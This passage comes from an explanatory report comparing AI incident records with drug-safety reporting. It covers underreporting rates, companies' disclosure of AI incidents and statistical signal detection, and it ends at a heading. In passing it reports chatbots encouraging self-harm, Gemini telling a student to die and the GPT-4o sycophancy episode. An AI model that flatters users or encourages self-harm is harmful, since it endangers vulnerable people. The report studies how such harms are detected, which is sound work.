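Babic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that problems with how people used a device were more likely to cause harm than problems with the device itself. Ten of the 18 use problems caused harm (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Several of the use problems involved a home heart monitor that showed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. The monitor can detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, and one owner delayed going to hospital because of the reading.

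Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to have caused harm, but device problems caused more harm in total. Most of the device problems had little to do with AI. One mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, typically because a part moved unexpectedly or a scan stopped midway. Extra X-rays made up more than half of all the harm. Algorithm errors were the main problem in only 25 reports. Use problems probably look more dangerous than they are, because the reporting rules cover some harmless malfunctions, while users' harmless mistakes rarely reach the FDA.

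Recalls show a similar pattern. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Usage problems were the most commonly reported kind among the recalled devices (12 devices), followed by software problems (11). Devices with reported usage problems had an estimated 3.3 times the recall rate of other devices, but the interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7. The paper says that use-related problems most often "triggered" recalls, but its data don't establish this, since a device can have a reported usage problem and be recalled for something else.

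The same study searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found no report in either for 826 of the devices. Of those 826, 22 were recalled, just over half of all the recalls. The search may have missed reports filed under other product names. Even so, the absence of reports in a mandatory reporting system was weak evidence that a device had no faults.

Some AI faults can't appear in a single report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have the disease. No individual patient's result proves the device wrong, because an 80% chance allows for a healthy patient. The fault is obvious only when someone looks at all 100 results together.

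### What a mismatch can and can't show

The table sorts some common harms by how much attention testers and experts give them and how often they appear in reports. The placements are approximate because each study uses its own categories.

| Pattern | Harm | Tests and expert lists | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested often, reported rarely | Help with chemical or biological weapons | An AILuminate category and a priority for the largest developers | Not among the main kinds of malicious use in the 499 generative AI incidents |
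| Tested often, reported rarely | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | OWASP's experts rank prompt injection first | 12th in the OWASP incident ranking; adversarial prompts in 19 of the 499 incidents |
| Reported often, tested rarely | Deepfake scams, impersonation and sexual images | Out of reach of tests that score only text | Behind much of the malicious use in 198 of the 499 incidents |
| Reported often, tested rarely | Dependence on a chatbot that acts like a person | Most benchmarks use single exchanges, though OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance | The main failure in 146 of the 1,331 incidents involving children |
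| Both | Discrimination and toxic content | 44% of the risks in model cards | 27% of AI Incident Database cases |
| Both | Leaks of sensitive information | Near the top of the OWASP expert ranking | Near the top of the OWASP incident ranking |

Report counts alone don't justify moving testers from the first two rows to the next two, because a harm can be rare in reports either because testing prevented it or because nobody saw it happen. Suppose people try a million times a year to get a chatbot to help with some crime. If it complies 10% of the time, it helps with 100,000 crimes, and if one in 10,000 of those becomes public, there will be 10 reports. If safeguards cut the compliance rate to 0.1%, it helps with 1,000 crimes, and if one in 100 of those becomes public, there will also be 10 reports.

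Severity also matters. A developer could reasonably spend more on preventing a single chemical attack than a thousand embarrassing mistakes, even if the attack never happens. OWASP's practitioners scored risks by importance, so their ranking need not match a count of recorded harms.

A harm can be reported often without testers having been careless. Li and colleagues found 80 incidents of undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, such as students handing in work that it had written. A chatbot that writes a competent essay has done what most users want, so the developer may have nothing to fix, and the remedy would probably come from schools.

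Comparing similar systems with and without a safeguard would be more informative than comparing categories. The sexual deepfake incidents hint at such a comparison. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool used, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, whose safeguards users can remove. One would expect this if the filters on commercial image generators were working, but the records don't show how many people tried those generators first and were refused.

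## How much harm goes unreported

No one knows what share of AI harms gets reported, which makes comparisons between tests and incident records harder to interpret. This share, called the reporting fraction, can't be calculated from reports alone because it also requires a count of unreported harms. The best estimates of reporting fractions come from medicine, where researchers have searched for unreported drug harms.

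### Estimates from medicine

A common way to measure underreporting is to check every patient in one place for drug reactions, then count how many reached the regulator. In *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*, researchers found 146 reactions on one hospital ward, two of which staff had formally reported.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared intensive searches with spontaneous reports. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%.

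The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious reactions much more often than reactions in general. In the general practice studies that looked at this, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In the hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported. Another 19 studies each followed a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, and a median of 85% of those reactions went unreported.

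Newer reviews mostly repeat these estimates. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* still relies on Hazell and Shakir's figure, and *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of reactions reported at 6% to 10%. Some countries have no current estimate. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* reports that Germany has none for either professionals or consumers.

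### Why clinicians don't report

In 1976 Bill Inman, a British drug-safety doctor, described attitudes that stop doctors from reporting, which became known as his "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon and colleagues found much the same attitudes in 65 studies from 36 countries. The table shows the average share of respondents who cited each reason, in the studies where that reason came up.

| Reason for not reporting | Average share of respondents | Number of studies |
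|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 38% | 56 |
| No form available | 37% | 22 |
| Belief that it is nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 22 |
| Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 33% | 55 |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe | 29% | 30 |
| Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 27% | 29 |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 20% | 19 |

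These surveys probably understate how much harm goes unreported, because doctors who ignore a survey about reporting may well fail to report harm too. Response rates were as low as 16%, and none of the studies described the people who didn't reply.

Several of these reasons come from forgetting that a report only has to record a suspicion.

### What raises reporting

Training clinicians seems to increase reporting. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of attempts to increase reporting. In five of them, hospitals or health authorities gave clinicians an education session, a reminder card and a report form. Reports roughly tripled, although the 95% interval was 1.5 to 5.9 times, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low-certainty. In a single study, a redesigned hospital discharge form with space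 for drug reactions doubled reports. The evidence was too weak to tell whether financial incentives or links in electronic patient records increased reporting.

Even a threefold increase in reporting would leave most reactions unreported. Applied to Hazell and Shakir's median, it would raise the fraction reported from 6% to 18%.

The type of training may matter. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance*, a separate analysis of randomized trials, found that workshops multiplied the odds of reporting by about six. Telephone sessions multiplied them by 2.6, but the interval included no effect. The gains can also fade. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, one medical center used posters, lectures, online learning and reminders, and its reporting rose to about 74 times that of two comparison centers. The increase gradually shrank during the study.

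Training also changes which reactions people report. In the studies that Shalviri and colleagues pooled, reports of previously unknown reactions rose 4.7-fold and reports about new drugs 8.7-fold, compared with threefold for all reports. Regulators would welcome that shift, since they know least about those reactions. But someone comparing counts from before and after the training could mistake the shift for a change in the drugs. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so it is unclear how much of the increase was useful.

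### Why unequal reporting matters more than low reporting

Suppose an analyst wants to rank two harms by how common they are and has only the reports to go on.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Times it occurs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reporting fraction | 10% | 0.5% |
| Reports | 100 | 50 |

Harm B is ten times as common as harm A, but A has twice as many reports. A taxonomy that weighted the two harms by reports would give A two-thirds of the weight, though it makes up one-eleventh of the cases.

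The number of reports is the number of harms multiplied by the reporting fraction, so

reports of A / reports of B = (cases of A / cases of B) × (reporting fraction of A / reporting fraction of B)

Here that is 1/10 × 20 = 2. The ranking is wrong whenever the less frequent harm is more likely to be reported and the gap in reporting rates is larger than the gap in frequency.

If the reporting fraction were 0.5% for both harms, there would be 5 reports of A and 50 of B. The record would miss 99.5% of cases, but the two harms would still be in the right order. If a campaign instead tripled the reporting of both harms in the table, there would be 300 reports of A and 150 of B, and the order would still be wrong.

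Reporting fractions for medicines and vaccines do differ by this much. In the table below, the Swedish figure comes from *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*, the two vaccine figures from *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020), and the Canadian and Australian figures from *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

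| Harm | Share reported |
|---|---|
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin peels off in sheets (674 cases in Canada) | 4% |
| Serious reactions at five Swedish hospitals | 14% |
| Bowel obstruction from intussusception after rotavirus vaccine, United States | 47% |
| Paralytic polio caused by oral polio vaccine, United States | 68% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian hospital (81 patients) | 72% |

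The first and last rows describe closely related reactions, and toxic epidermal necrolysis is often fatal, so severity can't explain the gap. A hospital that studies its own severe skin reactions probably reports more of them than most hospitals do, so reporting may depend as much on who sees a case as on the type of reaction.

Reporting rates also vary widely within a single country. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, divided British Yellow Card reports by hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction between 1996 and 2000. The ratio ranged from 0% to 130%. A ratio above 100% means there were more reports than hospital records, so these ratios aren't exact measures of the share of cases reported. In the United States, *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared reports to the FDA with the number of events expected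 from how many people took each drug. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the event.

Some of the variation in reporting is predictable. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that doctors and patients may report striking events such as suicidal behavior more readily than inconspicuous ones, and that publicity can increase the difference. News coverage is probably skewed toward striking events even more than doctors' reports are.

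### Self-driving cars: the news against mandatory reports

The closest AI equivalent to the hospital ward studies comes from Abraham and colleagues, who compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) with California's mandatory collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. Companies must file those reports within ten days of a collision, and the researchers treated them as the true record.

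The AIID recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and California recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The two sources count different things, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reporting fraction. California's reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The AIID's count includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supposed to be supervising.

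The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.015, so one count accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation. Abraham and colleagues shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction, and the strongest correlation they found was 0.199, at two months, which wasn't statistically significant.

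The correlation is weak partly because the numbers are small. Suppose California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the AIID recorded a random 8% of them. The AIID would then record about 0.7 a month, and chance alone would limit the correlation to about 0.44. The actual correlation is well below that, which suggests selective coverage, a difference in what the two sources count, or both.

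Abraham and colleagues also assigned each month to one of their six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phase depends on how high the count is for that series and whether it is rising, so the AIID could match California's phases despite having many fewer cases. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

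κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is close to zero, but much of the disagreement was unavoidable. The AIID had no cases in 46 of the months, which automatically put them in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that California's series never entered. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is still poor agreement. (The paper counts 85 months in total, but its dates span only 74. It also gives California's minimum as 0 in one place and at least 1 in another, so the exact values need some caution.)

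The AIID's 75 self-driving incidents since 2014 had an average reporting delay of 170 days. A curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to these delays implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports pull up the average. Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were, so analysts have to estimate how many incidents have not yet been reported.

These results don't mean that the AIID is badly run, because it wasn't designed to include a fixed share of all crashes, which measuring a trend would require. Its founding paper, by Sean McGregor, describes the goal as preventing AI failures from happening again. For that purpose, one well-documented crash is more useful than 20 forms about scraped bumpers, and the 75 incidents come with 565 news reports and other documents.

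Reading the documents recovers some of what the counts miss. Abraham and colleagues excluded the Teslas and the crashes outside California, then looked for events that marked a change in how companies were using the cars. They picked Waymo's first recorded collision in February 2016, a Cruise crash with several injuries in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. They say two of these line up with important shifts in California's data. The match is loose, because the shifts nearest to the Cruise crashes came about six months and two months before them. The researchers also already knew how events had turned out. A fairer test would give the same documents to experts who hadn't seen California's figures.

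### Do companies report their own incidents?

Companies often know about their failures before journalists do, so their disclosures might fill some of the gaps. In the United States, listed companies have to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Two studies from 2026 checked whether known AI incidents appear in these disclosures.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AIID to 21 US-listed companies and searched the filings that each company made over the following 12 months. They found:

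- four incidents (1.3%) that a filing identified specifically
- three for which a filing mentioned only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit
- 278 for which filings contained only general language about that kind of technology or harm
- 22 for which they found nothing related

On a second look, they moved one incident from the second group to the first. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their search had missed.

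The general language was often only loosely relevant. Of the 278 incidents, 84 had filings that mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved. The incidents that companies did disclose had usually cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million related to Cruise. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to be disclosed, but with only seven disclosures of any kind, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

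In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied a looser test to a larger sample of 1,901 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They checked whether the company's filings mentioned that type of risk at all, before or after the incident. For half of the incidents, the filings did not. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%), which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure. The two studies share many incidents, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

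Disclosure also depended on the kind of harm. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable information. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. But its filings contained no matching risk before or after changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80% that same month.

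Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mention harms in their filings when someone can make them pay for those harms. A person can sue a company that violates their privacy, but there is usually no obvious plaintiff when the public becomes less well informed. Their data can't prove this explanation because they didn't measure what each incident cost the company.

The share of incidents whose risk type was missing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Much of this improvement came from companies listing more AI risks after ChatGPT's release. Only 23 incidents, about 1%, led a company to revise its wording to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

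Neither study shows that companies broke the law, because an incident can be terrible for the people involved and still be too small to affect the share price of a company as large as Alphabet. Both studies also start from incidents that were already public, so they can't show how many others the companies know about. Many developers, including OpenAI, don't file with the US securities regulator. In the combined databases, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company that files, except Alphabet.

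### Harms that rarely become news

A harm reaches a news-based database only after five steps. Someone has to notice it, suspect an AI system and tell others. A journalist then has to publish the story, and an editor or software has to add it to the database. If each step had a 50% chance, about 3% of harms would get through. Hardly any will get through if even one step is almost impossible.

Some harms go unreported because the first or second step fails. People may never learn that an AI system rejected their job application or insurance claim. A job applicant also may not know whether she was harmed, since the program could have been right to reject her. The clinicians who doubted they could identify the cause of a reaction at least knew which drugs the patient had taken.

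Diffuse harms are hard to report because no single person loses much. Editors at the Turkish outlets could see their traffic collapse, but their former readers, who now saw fewer independent articles in their search results, had nothing specific to complain about. Slow harms are hard to report too. If a student gradually loses the ability to write without a chatbot, the loss doesn't happen on a particular day, so there is no obvious news story.

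Embarrassment stops people at the third step. Someone who sent money to a cloned voice, or who became attached to a chatbot and followed its advice, may not want even their family to know. Employers also have reasons to keep quiet, and employees may hide mistakes if they weren't supposed to be using AI. These people have more to be embarrassed about than a doctor who fears looking foolish for reporting a suspicion about a drug, because they would be admitting a mistake of their own.

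Language and location affect the last two steps. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies and probably under-record harms to less visible groups. The databases include the Turkish case, but it involved Google. They might not have included a similar failure by a small Turkish company.

Deepfake fraud, by contrast, has attracted publicity. In early 2026, an AIID blog post described it as "now a default business model". According to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* ran an article four days later with a headline that called the post a study. Coverage like this makes victims more likely to recognize what happened to them and journalists more likely to look for new cases. The AIID collects news stories, so its own publicity can increase its later counts.

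These are reasons to expect low reporting fractions for some AI harms, but estimating those fractions would require something like the hospital ward studies. A clinic could compare 1,000 notes written by an AI scribe with recordings of the appointments, count the harmful errors, and check how many of them staff or patients had reported. The result would apply only to that kind of scribe in that kind of clinic. The many studies behind Hazell and Shakir's estimate were also small, and each was limited to a few settings.

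### What an incomplete record can still reveal

Supporters of incident-based categories can reasonably reply that one credible report may be enough to add a harm to a list, since that requires knowing only that the harm happens, not how often.

If each case has the same independent chance f of being reported, the chance of at least one report after n cases is 1 − (1 − f)^n. That chance reaches 95% after about 3/f cases, which is the rule of three again.

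| Reporting fraction | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 10% (harm A) | 29 |
| 6% (Hazell and Shakir's median) | 49 |
| 0.5% (harm B) | 598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Harm B occurs 10,000 times, so the database would almost certainly include it. Both A and B would then be listed, though ranked in the wrong order. Analysts can therefore use incident reports to choose a taxonomy's categories, even when they can't use them to decide how much weight to give each one.

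The reply has limits, because low reporting still delays discovery. In this example, about 600 people might suffer harm B before anyone could be confident of seeing a first report, compared with about 29 for harm A. Someone also has to recognize that the report describes something new. The formula fails for harms whose reporting fraction is practically zero, because no number of cases will produce a report. The job applicant who never learns that a program rejected her can't report it, so finding the harm would take an audit of the program's decisions.

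## Finding a signal in reports

Even a database that misses most harms can show that one product receives an unusual kind of report. Drug regulators look for such patterns with disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of harms in one drug's reports with the mix in reports about all other drugs. They don't need to know how many people took each drug to make this comparison.

### The two-by-two table

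The analyst chooses one product and one harm, then sorts every report in the database into four cells, according to whether it involves that product and whether it involves that harm. In an invented AI database of 7,000 reports, 300 involve System X, a chatbot, and 30 of those concern encouragement of self-harm. The other 6,700 reports involve other systems, and 70 of those concern the same harm.

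| | Encouraged self-harm | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | a = 30 | b = 270 | 300 |
| All other systems | c = 70 | d = 6,630 | 6,700 |

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied to Britain's Yellow Card data. It divides the harm's share of X's reports by its share of the other systems' reports:

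PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (30/300) / (70/6,700) = 9.6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (30 × 6,630) / (270 × 70) = 10.5

The two measures are close whenever the harm makes up a small part of the reports.

The information component (IC) starts from an expected count. Self-harm accounts for 100 of the 7,000 reports in the whole database. If it had nothing to do with which system people used, X's 300 reports would include about 300 × 100/7,000 = 4.3 of them. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected. The version in *Molecular basis of mood and cognitive adverse events*, which comes from the center that runs VigiBase, adds 0.5 to both counts:

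IC = log2[(30 + 0.5) / (4.3 + 0.5)] = 2.7

An IC of 0 means the database holds as many reports as expected, and each additional point doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports. An IC of 2.7 is therefore about 6.4 times the expected number. This ratio is lower than the PRR mainly because X's own 30 reports also raise the expected count.

All three measures depend on the comparison reports. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the European regulator's guidance on signal detection, assumes that these reports cover a wide range of products, most of which don't cause the harm. This assumption is reasonable for a database of several thousand drugs, but would be less so for an AI database in which three chatbots with similar faults account for most of the comparison reports.

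### Where to set the threshold

Analysts usually flag a pair of product and harm if it meets one of these rules:

- The PRR is at least 2, with at least three reports and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. (Chi-square measures how far the four counts depart from what chance would produce.)
- The lower end of the ROR's 95% interval is above 1, with at least three reports, or five in some studies.
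- The lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above 0.

System X passes all three easily. Its chi-square is about 157, and the lower end of its IC interval is about 2.1. The interval for the ROR is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] = 6.7 to 16.4

The smallest cell contributes most to the width of the interval, so 6,630 unrelated reports can't make up for a shortage of relevant ones.

*Metformin-associated diarrhea in FAERS*, from October 2026, still uses the first two of these rules. According to EMA, the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of measure. A low threshold produces more false signals than reviewers can investigate, and a high one delays or prevents real discoveries. To reduce false signals, EMA prefers to require more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a drug may cause a harm while raising its frequency only slightly.

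Some false signals are inevitable because analysts test so many pairs. An AI database covering 50 systems and 40 harms would have 2,000 system-harm pairs. If none of the systems had an unusual problem, a rule with a 2.5% error rate would still flag about 50 pairs.

A flagged pair is therefore only a reason to read the reports. Reviewers check whether the harm is already known, whether the cases resemble one another and whether the timing makes sense. This is difficult for outsiders using FAERS, because the public files leave out the written accounts of each case to protect patients' privacy. It is easier with AI incident databases, which link to the news stories.

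### Why small counts need shrinkage

Suppose a new chatbot has one report that it encouraged self-harm, where 0.02 reports were expected, and another system has 100 reports where 2 were expected. Both have a raw ratio of 50, but a single person's report is weak evidence.

Adding 0.5 to both counts separates the two ratios. The first falls to 1.5/0.52 = 2.9 and the second only to 100.5/2.5 = 40. This is Bayesian shrinkage, in which the analyst assumes at first that the true ratio is probably near 1 and gives the data more weight as reports accumulate. The added halves work like half a report observed and half a report expected before any data arrive. With one report, the lower end of the IC interval is well below 0, so the analyst doesn't flag the first system.

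Raw ratios have produced some odd results in medicine. In *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way*, Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues (2017) found that FAERS appeared to link Prozac to sex chromosome abnormalities, with a statistically significant ratio of 2.96 based on one case.

Shrinkage also weakens real signals about new products and rare harms. In *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*, Huang and Chakraborty (2026) try to recover some of these signals by sharing information across similar drugs. In their simulations with many weak signals, this often at least doubled the share of true signals found while keeping false discoveries under control. Analysts could similarly share information across chatbots built on the same underlying model.

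Similar products don't always share a harm, though. Regulators quickly recognized that the statin cerivastatin was causing fatal muscle breakdown, partly because they knew other statins could damage muscle. But when the painkiller rofecoxib turned out to cause heart attacks, doctors suspected its relative celecoxib too. A trial of about 24,000 patients eventually found celecoxib's risk comparable to that of ibuprofen and naproxen. Huang and Chakraborty's model therefore lets each drug have its own pattern as well as a shared one.

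### How publicity can hide a signal

Now suppose a newspaper runs a series about other chatbots encouraging self-harm, and 500 users of those chatbots send in reports. System X hasn't changed and still has 300 reports, 30 of them about self-harm. But c rises from 70 to 570, and the other systems' total rises from 6,700 to 7,200.

| Measure | Before the publicity | After 500 more reports about other systems |
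|---|---|---|
| PRR (95% interval) | 9.6 (6.3 to 14.4) | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.8) |
| ROR (95% interval) | 10.5 (6.7 to 16.4) | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) |
| Expected reports for X | 4.3 | 24 |
| IC | 2.7 | 0.3 |

X no longer passes any of the three rules. Pharmacovigilance researchers call this masking. It happens whether or not the 500 reports are accurate, because the measures show only whether X stands out from the rest. If all chatbots encouraged self-harm equally often, none would stand out.

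Publicity about X itself would have the opposite effect. If the newspaper had written about X, and 60 more X users had reported self-harm, X's PRR would have risen from 9.6 to 24.

An analyst who suspects masking can recalculate the ratio month by month or leave out the publicized reports, which in this example brings X's PRR back to 9.6. In practice, it is hard to tell which reports the publicity prompted. The analyst can also calculate the ratio within subgroups, such as region or user age. EMA found that subgroups improved signal detection in large international databases but might not in small ones.

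Narrow comparisons can also cause masking. The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. The signal may vanish if analysts compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too. Similarly, comparing a companion chatbot only with other companion chatbots would hide any harm they all cause. The review recommends starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

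### Why a ratio of reports isn't a risk

A PRR of 9.6 doesn't mean that X's users are 9.6 times as likely to meet with encouraged self-harm. The number of self-harm reports about a system is its number of users, times the risk per user, times the reporting fraction. Dividing by the system's total reports cancels the number of users, which leaves

PRR = relative risk × (X's reporting fraction for self-harm / other systems' fraction) ÷ (X's total reports per user / other systems' total reports per user)

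The PRR equals the relative risk only if both of the ratios in brackets are 1, or if they cancel out. X's users might be unusually willing to report self-harm, which would raise the PRR. The PRR would also be higher if X had few other faults, because self-harm would then make up a larger share of its reports.

A system's PRR for one harm can fall because the system starts causing another. Suppose a bug in X starts deleting people's files, and 2,700 of them report it. Self-harm now makes up 30 of X's 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the PRR for self-harm falls to 0.96, even though X encourages self-harm as often as before. A low PRR therefore isn't evidence that a product is safe.

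The ratio can also reflect why people use a product, since people may turn to companion chatbots because they are already emotionally distressed. Maciejewski and colleagues estimated that in about 5% of FAERS reports, the listed side effects include the condition the drug is meant to treat. Reports listed diabetes as a side effect of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, 1.57 times as often as expected, a highly statistically significant result.

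Studies that compared these ratios with relative risks from epidemiological research found only weak to moderate correlations. The review cites an analysis of 100 published disproportionality studies, which found that many overstated causal links or used the ratios to compare the safety of different drugs. Ranking AI systems by their PRRs would be the same mistake. Calculating rates requires data on use, so for vaccines, *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) had to combine VAERS with two other studies to estimate a risk.

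### A success: rotavirus vaccine

RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale after regulators licensed it on August 31, 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea in young children. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* reports that in earlier trials of several rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into the next part and blocks it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the label, and health officials asked doctors to report any cases.

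Between December 18, 1998, and June 2, 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield. It had received four after other vaccines in the previous eight years. A Bayesian screen run in hindsight flags the combination of RotaShield and intussusception in February 1999, when the database held only four such cases.

CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from July 1999, made a different comparison that looked much less alarming. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and before the vaccine existed about 51 in every 100,000 infants developed intussusception each year. The number of cases expected by chance in the week after a dose was therefore about

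1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

VAERS had 15 reports by then. Fourteen of those children had received the vaccine before June, and 11 of the 14 fell ill within a week of a dose. By this calculation, there were slightly fewer cases than chance would produce.

The two comparisons disagree because of underreporting. Doctors fail to report many cases after every vaccine, so when an analyst compares one vaccine's reports with another's, the missing cases largely cancel out. The 15 expected cases came from hospital records, which miss far fewer. If doctors had reported only half of the cases after RotaShield, the true number within a week would have been about 22. (The first comparison isn't perfect either, since doctors had been asked to look out for intussusception after this vaccine in particular.)

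The timing also looked suspicious, since 13 of the 15 children fell ill after their first dose and 12 within a week of some dose. Early data from a California health plan suggested that the risk was 5.7 times as high in the week after vaccination, but with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. None of this was conclusive, but on July 16 CDC recommended postponing the vaccine because the three sources agreed and the next rotavirus season was still months away in most of the country.

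Larger studies confirmed the link. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* reports that in one study infants were 37 times as likely to develop the condition three to seven days after a first dose, and in another they were 30 times as likely. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

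By the end of that year, VAERS had received 112 reports, even though vaccinations had stopped in July. Nearly all the increase came from people reporting older cases after the announcement. Dating the harm by when the reports arrived would have made it seem to surge after vaccinations stopped.

With RotaShield, as in the GPT-4o sycophancy episode, experts had already thought of the harm, and the reports showed that it was happening often enough to act on.

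### A failure: rofecoxib and heart attacks

Intussusception is rare, and the cases began soon after a dose. Heart attacks are common, and the patients most likely to take a painkiller for arthritis are often already at risk of one.

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, reached the market in 1999. In a trial submitted to the FDA in June 2000, 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Researchers at first thought the gap existed because naproxen protected the heart. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004 after a placebo-controlled trial found the same danger.

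Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, checked when reports in VigiBase would have produced a signal. They used a shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports and flagged the drug once the lower end of the ratio's 90% interval reached 2. That happened in the last quarter of 2004, just after the withdrawal. The figure then climbed to 48 by 2006, when nobody was taking the drug. Of the 2,422 reports, 2,260 (93%) concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported after it.

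Health records, which don't depend on a doctor suspecting the drug, did much better. In a network of European databases covering 30 million people, patients taking rofecoxib were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of other patients by the third quarter of 2000.

The four-year gap is probably an overestimate. The health-record analysis didn't adjust for other differences between patients, and analysts might have waited up to a year for the data. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, a UK study that adjusted for such differences, found that the drug raised the risk of major cardiovascular events by only about 18%. The increase became statistically significant in the third year of sales.

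VigiBase may also have contained more evidence than Patadia and colleagues found, because they searched for three terms that included "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction". Maciejewski and colleagues found that heart attacks made up a large share of rofecoxib's FAERS reports from 1999 onwards, though some of these may be early heart attacks reported years later. They also found that the number of reports from lawyers grew substantially after a journal published the first trial, while the number from doctors stayed the same.

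Extra cases of a common harm are hard to detect. Suppose a product causes 20 extra cases that reach the database. If the expected number is 2, the analyst sees 22 cases, or 11 times as many as expected. If the expected number is 200, the analyst sees 220, or 1.1 times as many, which could be due to chance.

Many AI harms are more like heart attacks than like intussusception. If a chatbot makes its users slightly lonelier, few people will suspect the chatbot, since plenty of people are lonely without one. But a chatbot that gives someone instructions for self-harm leaves a transcript that points to the cause. Disproportionality analysis would probably detect the harm from self-harm instructions and miss the added loneliness.

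### Testing reports as they arrive

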